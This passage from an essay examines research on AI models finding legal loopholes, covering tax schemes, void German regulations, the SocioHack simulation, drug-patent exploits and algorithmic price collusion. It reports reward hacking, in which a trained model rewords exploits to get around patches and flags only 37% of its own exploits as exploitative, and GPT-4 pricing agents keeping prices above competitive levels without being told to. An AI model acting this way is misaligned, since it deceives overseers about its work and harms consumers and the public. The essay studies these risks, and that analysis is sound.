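The third task comes closest to what Schneier predicted. The model had to devise a scheme using only the legal extracts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal. A tax-law expert graded the results, giving a 3 only to schemes that would work under the law provided, achieve the goal and make commercial sense. A scheme did not have to match the known one to get a 3. Because grading took so long, the researchers ran this task on only two models, both from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview got a 3 for 11 of its 36 schemes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 7.

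One of o1-preview's successes appears to be new. The strategy combines a common trust fund, which pools money that a bank manages for several trusts, with two offsetting financial bets. The taxpayer would receive most of the loss from one bet, while other investors would receive most of the gain from the other. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources for the idea and did not find it. A tax adviser may already have thought of it, since advisers keep their schemes private, but private documents describing it are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

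It is unclear whether the scheme would survive a challenge. The expert judged it against the legal extracts in the prompt, and nobody has reported testing it with the IRS or in court. Paired bets that mainly produce a tax loss are also an obvious target for an anti-abuse doctrine.

The models were poor judges of these schemes. When the researchers asked newer models to grade a sample of the 72, the models' marks correlated only weakly or moderately with the expert's (0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Claude never gave a 0 and marked half the schemes higher than the expert did. This supports Schneier's expectation that lawyers would have to sort an AI's good ideas from its bad ones. That sorting could cost more than the search, since reconstructing a single known scheme takes nine hours or more of expert time.

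All these scores are now old, and nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models on either the legal puzzles or the tax schemes. There are signs that models have become better at legal work. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a test in which sixteen professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who had written them. Across nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's three times out of four. Explaining contract law to students is a different skill from finding a loophole, but a 10% score from early 2025 is a poor guide to what a model can do at the end of 2026.

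### German regulations that may be void

In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* (October 28, 2026), Ringe and Folkerts reported that they had used language models to find "a substantial number" of vulnerabilities in German law. As far as they know, nobody had recorded these before. They published only some of them, leaving out those that might do serious harm if exploited, so the published cases probably understate the damage the full set could do.

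Their case study depends on a citation rule in the German constitution. The German parliament often passes statutes that let the government settle the details by regulation. Article 80(1) requires such a regulation to cite the statutory provision that authorizes it. If the government leaves out the citation, the part of the regulation that needed it is void. In 1999 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a regulation on cages for laying hens, partly because the government had not cited its legal basis in full.

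To check a regulation against this rule, the model has to work out what each provision does, find the statutory power that covers it, and compare that power with the ones the government cited. This doesn't require a clever scheme, but it means reading two or three legal texts together, and few people would do that for every regulation in force.

One example concerns the Occupational Diseases Regulation, which lists the illnesses that count as work-related for Germany's statutory accident insurance. A council of medical experts advises the labor ministry on what to add. On July 16, 2026, the government amended the regulation to make the council's advisory materials confidential, even after its deliberations end. The amendment cited section 9(1) of Book VII of the Social Code, which lets the government designate diseases. But the government's power to make rules about the council's status and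 organization comes from the next subsection, 9(1a), which it did not cite. Ringe and Folkerts conclude that the confidentiality rule "may be void."

The government could argue that citing subsection (1) was enough, because subsection (1a) requires it to settle these details "in the regulation under subsection 1." But the Constitutional Court has required regulations to name the specific provision that authorizes them, and subsection (1) does not mention the council's papers. Ringe and Folkerts probably have the better argument, but no court appears to have ruled on it and no ministry appears to have acknowledged a mistake. Their more general claim to have found regulations with void provisions is stronger than the evidence for this case allows.

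Memorization probably doesn't explain this find. The amendment was about three months old when they published the result, and a model could hardly have learned of a flaw that nobody had written about.

Even if the rule is void, that may be of little use to anyone. A worker seeking compensation, or a company hoping to keep a disease off the list, could ask for the council's papers and argue that nothing makes them confidential. The applicant would still need a legal right to see them, and Germany's freedom of information law has a separate exemption that can protect official deliberations. The flaw also falls short of a Legal Zero-Day, because somebody would probably have to sue before it had any effect, and the damage would be small. Void provisions that impose a fee or a fine, for example, could matter more, because the people who have to pay would have a reason to challenge them.

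Anti-abuse doctrines would not help the government here, because the constitution makes the formality binding. A judge who agrees that the citation is missing cannot uphold the provision just because its purpose was sensible.

In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the German examples as demonstrations of what he had been writing about since 2021. He called the work "still in its early stages, but definitely something that's coming."

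### Planted, known and unrecorded flaws

Sadler and Sherburn could calculate a detection rate because they knew where every planted flaw was. Nobody can calculate that rate for real law, because the total number of flaws is unknown. For the German regulations, the more useful number would be the share of suspected flaws that turn out to be real, which lawyers or courts would have to determine. Results from planted flaws may not carry over to real statutes, because a lawyer designed each planted flaw to be hard to spot, and accidental flaws may be easier or harder to find.

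Researchers can check a model's answers against known schemes, but the model may have read about those schemes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues argue that their models remembered little, because otherwise the models would have scored higher. That is reasonable for the schemes the models got wrong, but they may still have remembered some of those they got right. The same problem could affect *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), in which models search old versions of real regulations for loopholes that regulators later closed.

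Schneier's forecast was about AI finding unknown loopholes that people can use for gain. The tax study comes close to showing such gain, since 18 of 72 schemes were judged workable, but people had already picked out the few relevant pages of law and supplied a goal that a known scheme could meet. A bank starting with the whole tax code would have to find those pages first. In the German study, nobody had already marked the flaw in the law for the models, but the confidentiality rule offers little obvious profit. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an AI searches an entire tax code, finds a loophole that experts did not know about, and produces a scheme that survives an audit.

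## What happens after an AI finds a loophole

Software companies usually want to fix flaws found in their products. In his May 2026 essay on Anthropic's Mythos model, Schneier gives the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and then fixed them. He concedes that exploiting a flaw still seems easier than fixing one, and he expects a dangerous few years. In the long run, though, he thinks AI will help defenders more than attackers.

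Schneier is more pessimistic about fixing laws than software. A software company can patch its product in days, he writes, but a country generally takes years to amend its tax code, and lobbyists press legislators to leave it unchanged. In the abstract of a talk, he says that AI will find hacks at computer speed, while people patch their social systems at human speed. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, calls AI hacking of social, economic and political systems "a difference in kind, not just degree."

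Saying that software is patched in days and law in years somewhat overstates the gap. Many users never install software patches, and some devices cannot receive them, while a change in the law binds everybody from the day it takes effect. Tax authorities can also act quickly when they only have to interpret a statute, as the IRS did with prepaid property tax. Incentives differ more than speed does. Mozilla gains nothing from a hole in Firefox, but fund managers gain a great deal from the carried interest loophole and can lobby the people who would have to close it.

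Some invented figures show how a backlog could build up. Suppose AI systems find 100 usable loopholes in a tax code in one year and none afterward, and the legislature closes ten at the end of each year. The last ten stay open for a decade, and the average loophole stays open for five and a half years. If each costs the government $50 million a year, the total loss is $27.5 billion, compared with $5 billion if the legislature had closed all 100 after one year. If the AI systems keep finding 100 a year, 900 will be open after ten years and the number will still be growing.

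The real figures could be much better. Courts might reject half the schemes under anti-abuse doctrines, and one well-drafted statute can close several loopholes at once. A sensible legislature would also start with the most expensive loopholes, but their users have the most to spend on keeping them open. If Schneier is right about money's role in normalizing loopholes, the legislature will tend to close the least expensive ones first.

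Nobody knows whether such a backlog has started to form. Schneier only conjectures that investment banks are already searching tax codes in secret. If they are, the secrecy matters as much as the search, because a government cannot patch a loophole it doesn't know about. A researcher who finds a flaw in Firefox can report it to Mozilla, but a bank that finds a tax loophole would rather sell it to clients. The United States and Britain require advisers to disclose certain kinds of tax scheme, but the rules help only if they cover the new scheme.

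### A simulated contest between loopholes and patches

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu of King's College London and four colleagues simulate what happens when an AI keeps searching for loopholes while someone keeps patching them. Their test bed, SocioHack, contains 72 rule systems. Thirty-two reproduce real regulations, including a US rule on insider trading and the conditions on airline tickets, as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes. The last 20 move those institutions to settings such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, so that a model cannot recognize them.

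In each round, the model being trained, a fairly small open-weight model called Qwen3-30B, reads the rules, the scoring system and the patches so far, then writes six plans for getting a high score. Google's Gemini 3 Flash acts as the simulator. It identifies the actions in each plan, applies fixed rules about their consequences that are hidden from Qwen, and adds up the points. A plan gets no reward if it violates a patch, some if it complies, and more if it also beats the best earlier score. The training then makes Qwen more likely to write plans like the rewarded ones. When a plan exploits a loophole, Gemini writes a patch that takes effect in the next round.

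Nobody tells Qwen to look for loopholes, so any it finds are a case of reward hacking. But the reward encourages it to look for them, since the surest way to earn more is to find a loophole that the patches don't cover.

After ten rounds on each of the 32 real regulations, the training had recovered 61.25% of the historical patches. A patch counted as recovered if at least one plan exploited the flaw it had closed. Of all the exploits the training found, 90.85% matched a historical patch. When Liu and colleagues asked the untrained model for the same number of plans, without showing it any patches, it recovered 53.75%. Most of what the training found was therefore within reach of the untrained model.

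Training was not the best method on the invented rule systems. In the realistic ones it recovered 51.95%, about the same as a method that generates new plans from old ones (52.39%). In the fantasy versions it recovered 52.10%, well below repeated sampling at 60.60%. Liu and colleagues explain that each invented system has its weaknesses concentrated around one planted loophole, so a search soon runs out of things to find, whereas real regulations have several. That is plausible, but another difference is that the model could have read about the real regulations.

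One of their examples suggests that Qwen had already read about some of these loopholes. The airline plan includes buying "hidden city" tickets, taking only carry-on luggage, and booking in incognito mode. With a hidden city ticket, a traveler books a connecting flight and leaves at the connection because this costs less than flying there directly. The plan matched nine of the ten historical patches for airline tickets. But frequent fliers have posted these tips online for years, including the one about incognito mode, which has little evidence behind it, and Qwen was probably repeating them. Memory of particular cases can't explain all the results, because the methods also found about half of the planted flaws in invented worlds that no model had read about. However, those worlds follow ten standard types of loophole, and another AI model wrote most of the text.

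The simulator is another weak point. Human reviewers accepted about 90% of Gemini's readings of what a plan involved, and agreed with 93 of 100 of its decisions on whether an exploit matched a patch. These checks show that Gemini read the plans sensibly, but not that the plans would have worked on a real regulator. The plans' feasibility ratings, which averaged 2.8 out of 4 on the real regulations, also came from Gemini. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence of a mechanism and don't estimate economic damage.

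### Why the patches did not end the search

Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations. New loopholes kept accumulating, reaching 65 for airline tickets and 64 for drug patents, but only 12 for the salary cap in professional basketball. Many of the patches blocked the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism, so later plans did much the same thing in language that complied with the patch. The Treasury's patch for the cap on state and local tax deductions had the same weakness, since it stopped the charitable funds but not the partnership taxes.

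Steady patching still seems to have made loopholes harder to find and less profitable, although it never closed them all. In most of the five systems, the best score came early and later exploits earned less. In the hundredth round, no plan passed in four of the systems, and only one of six passed in the fifth. These figures are rough because each round had only six plans.

Other defenses did less. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by 20 delayed the first exploit but hardly reduced the share of historical patches that the model recovered. The model often refused when Liu and colleagues explicitly asked it to hack a system, but almost never when they asked for a high score. It flagged 37% of its own exploits as exploitative when asked to review them. A company that relies on its model to flag loopholes would therefore hear about only a minority of them.

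SocioHack leaves out the part of the process that Schneier cares about most, which is how people decide whether to patch a loophole or accept it. Gemini writes a patch as soon as an exploit succeeds, and the patch takes effect in the next round. Nobody lobbies against it, challenges it in court or repeals it. SocioHack can therefore test whether patches work, but it cannot test normalization, because no exploit in it can become accepted. The simulation also doesn't include anyone who would be harmed by a bad patch. The drug-patent rules had collected 58 patches by the end, and honest drug companies would have had to comply with all of them. Real patches can also create new bugs, as happened to the families of dead service members after 2017.

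### Three drug-patent loopholes

Under the US Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company that wants to sell a generic drug can challenge the patents on the brand-name version. If the brand's owner sues in time, the Food and Drug Administration generally has to wait 30 months before approving the generic. Brand owners discovered that they could start another 30-month wait by registering more patents during the first. Congress did not close this loophole until 2003, when it limited each generic application to one 30-month wait.

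In a second exploit, the brand-name company paid the generic company to drop its challenge and stay off the market for some years. The two companies can then share the monopoly profits, which patients and insurers pay for. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that such payments can violate antitrust law, but it declined to presume them illegal, so courts judge each deal separately. Congress has never banned them outright.

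In "product hopping," a company moves patients to a slightly changed version of a drug, covered by newer patents, before a generic of the old version arrives. One Senate bill from 2025 would prohibit this, and another would limit how many patents a company can sue over when a rival copies a biological drug. According to Liu and colleagues, Congress had enacted neither by 2026.

In the simulation, the first patch resembled the 2003 statute, the next ones resembled the 2013 ruling, and later ones resembled the bills. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that the search can anticipate reform, but the evidence is thin. They report the pattern for a single rule system with only two dated reforms, which would appear in the right order half the time by chance. Gemini wrote the patches, and its training data probably included descriptions of both reforms. The simulation also could not reproduce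 the difference between the three outcomes. All three loopholes were patched within a few rounds, whereas in Washington one led to a statute, one led to a court ruling that leaves room for argument, and one remains open.

### Pricing software

US antitrust law has a loophole that an AI could use without anyone asking it to. The law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but generally allows each to set high prices independently. This rule is based on the assumption that competitors find it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other.

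Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested that assumption in a 2024 experiment, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They had two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and was told to maximize its long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion and the agents could not communicate, but prices still settled above the competitive level. When the researchers reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices fell somewhat but remained above that level. The agents' written plans showed a concern with avoiding price wars.

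Here the exploit came from an ordinary business goal, which is what Schneier fears. But GPT-4 is an old model, and prices are easiest to keep high in a market with two nearly identical sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a 2026 paper by Jussi Keppo and colleagues, argues that such collusion breaks down easily. Nobody seems to have shown language-model agents colluding in a real market.

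The legal response so far concerns software that people designed. RealPage, a Texas company, collected private data on rents and vacancies from competing landlords and used it to recommend a rent for each apartment. The news organization ProPublica reported on the software in October 2022, and the Justice Department and eight states sued in August 2024, arguing that landlords who pooled their data through RealPage were breaking the antitrust laws. The case shows how long the authorities take to act once a practice is public. It isn't evidence that AI finds loopholes by itself, because the recommendations didn't surprise anyone who had built or bought the product.

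In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and to train its models only on private lease data at least a year old. The settlement partly patches the loophole and partly normalizes it, since RealPage can keep selling rent recommendations under official terms.

New York went further in October 2025 and became the first state to ban rent-setting software that coordinates between landlords. RealPage sued the following month, saying the law violated its right to free speech. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to every industry, and targets companies that use a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or pressure others into following its prices. Both laws deal with software that competitors share, and would be harder to apply to two companies that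 each ran their own agent and never exchanged data, as in the GPT-4 experiment. If that became common, the laws would have closed one exploit and left the mechanism in place, as SocioHack's patches did.

### Testing bills before they become law

A government could also search for loopholes before anyone can use them. Liu and colleagues propose testing rules with AI before they take effect. In the passage that Schneier quotes on his blog, the German researchers who found possibly void regulations expect lawmakers to need advanced AI to harden their legislation. Schneier also argues for using AI defensively in his November 2026 newsletter, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

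*Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) starts with a precedent from software. Windows used to crash often, partly because of faulty drivers, the programs that let it communicate with printers and other hardware. Microsoft began checking drivers before release with a model checker, a tool that uses logic to search for ways a program could go wrong.

Such a tool needs a statement of what must never happen. That is fairly easy to write for a device driver, because nobody wants Windows to crash. But for a tax bill, somebody has to say which results would count as abuse, and the bill's supporters may disagree. A language model can guess the bill's purpose from its text and the committee reports, but if the legislators had different purposes, no test can settle which one was right.

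The practical obstacles look smaller. Legislators often change bills at the last minute, as in December 2017, when the Senate passed its version of the tax act with handwritten changes in the margins. A test would have to run again on the final text, but an AI could do that much faster than a team of lawyers. Lawyers would still have to check the results, as Liu and colleagues insist. Even if SocioHack's recall of about 61% carried over to new bills, which nobody has shown, the test would miss almost four in ten of the loopholes that later needed a patch. A bank could look for those by running its own test on the published bill. Testing new bills also wouldn't address loopholes in tax law already in force.

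A test also doesn't help when legislators don't want a patch. They have known about the carried interest loophole for decades. If a test flagged a loophole in a bill and Congress passed the bill unchanged, the loophole would be more like a provision planted by lobbyists than a bug. Publishing the test results before the vote would at least force the sponsors to defend the clause in public, but Congress could still ignore the results. It already receives public cost estimates for major bills, and in July 2025 it passed a tax act that its own budget office expected to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years.
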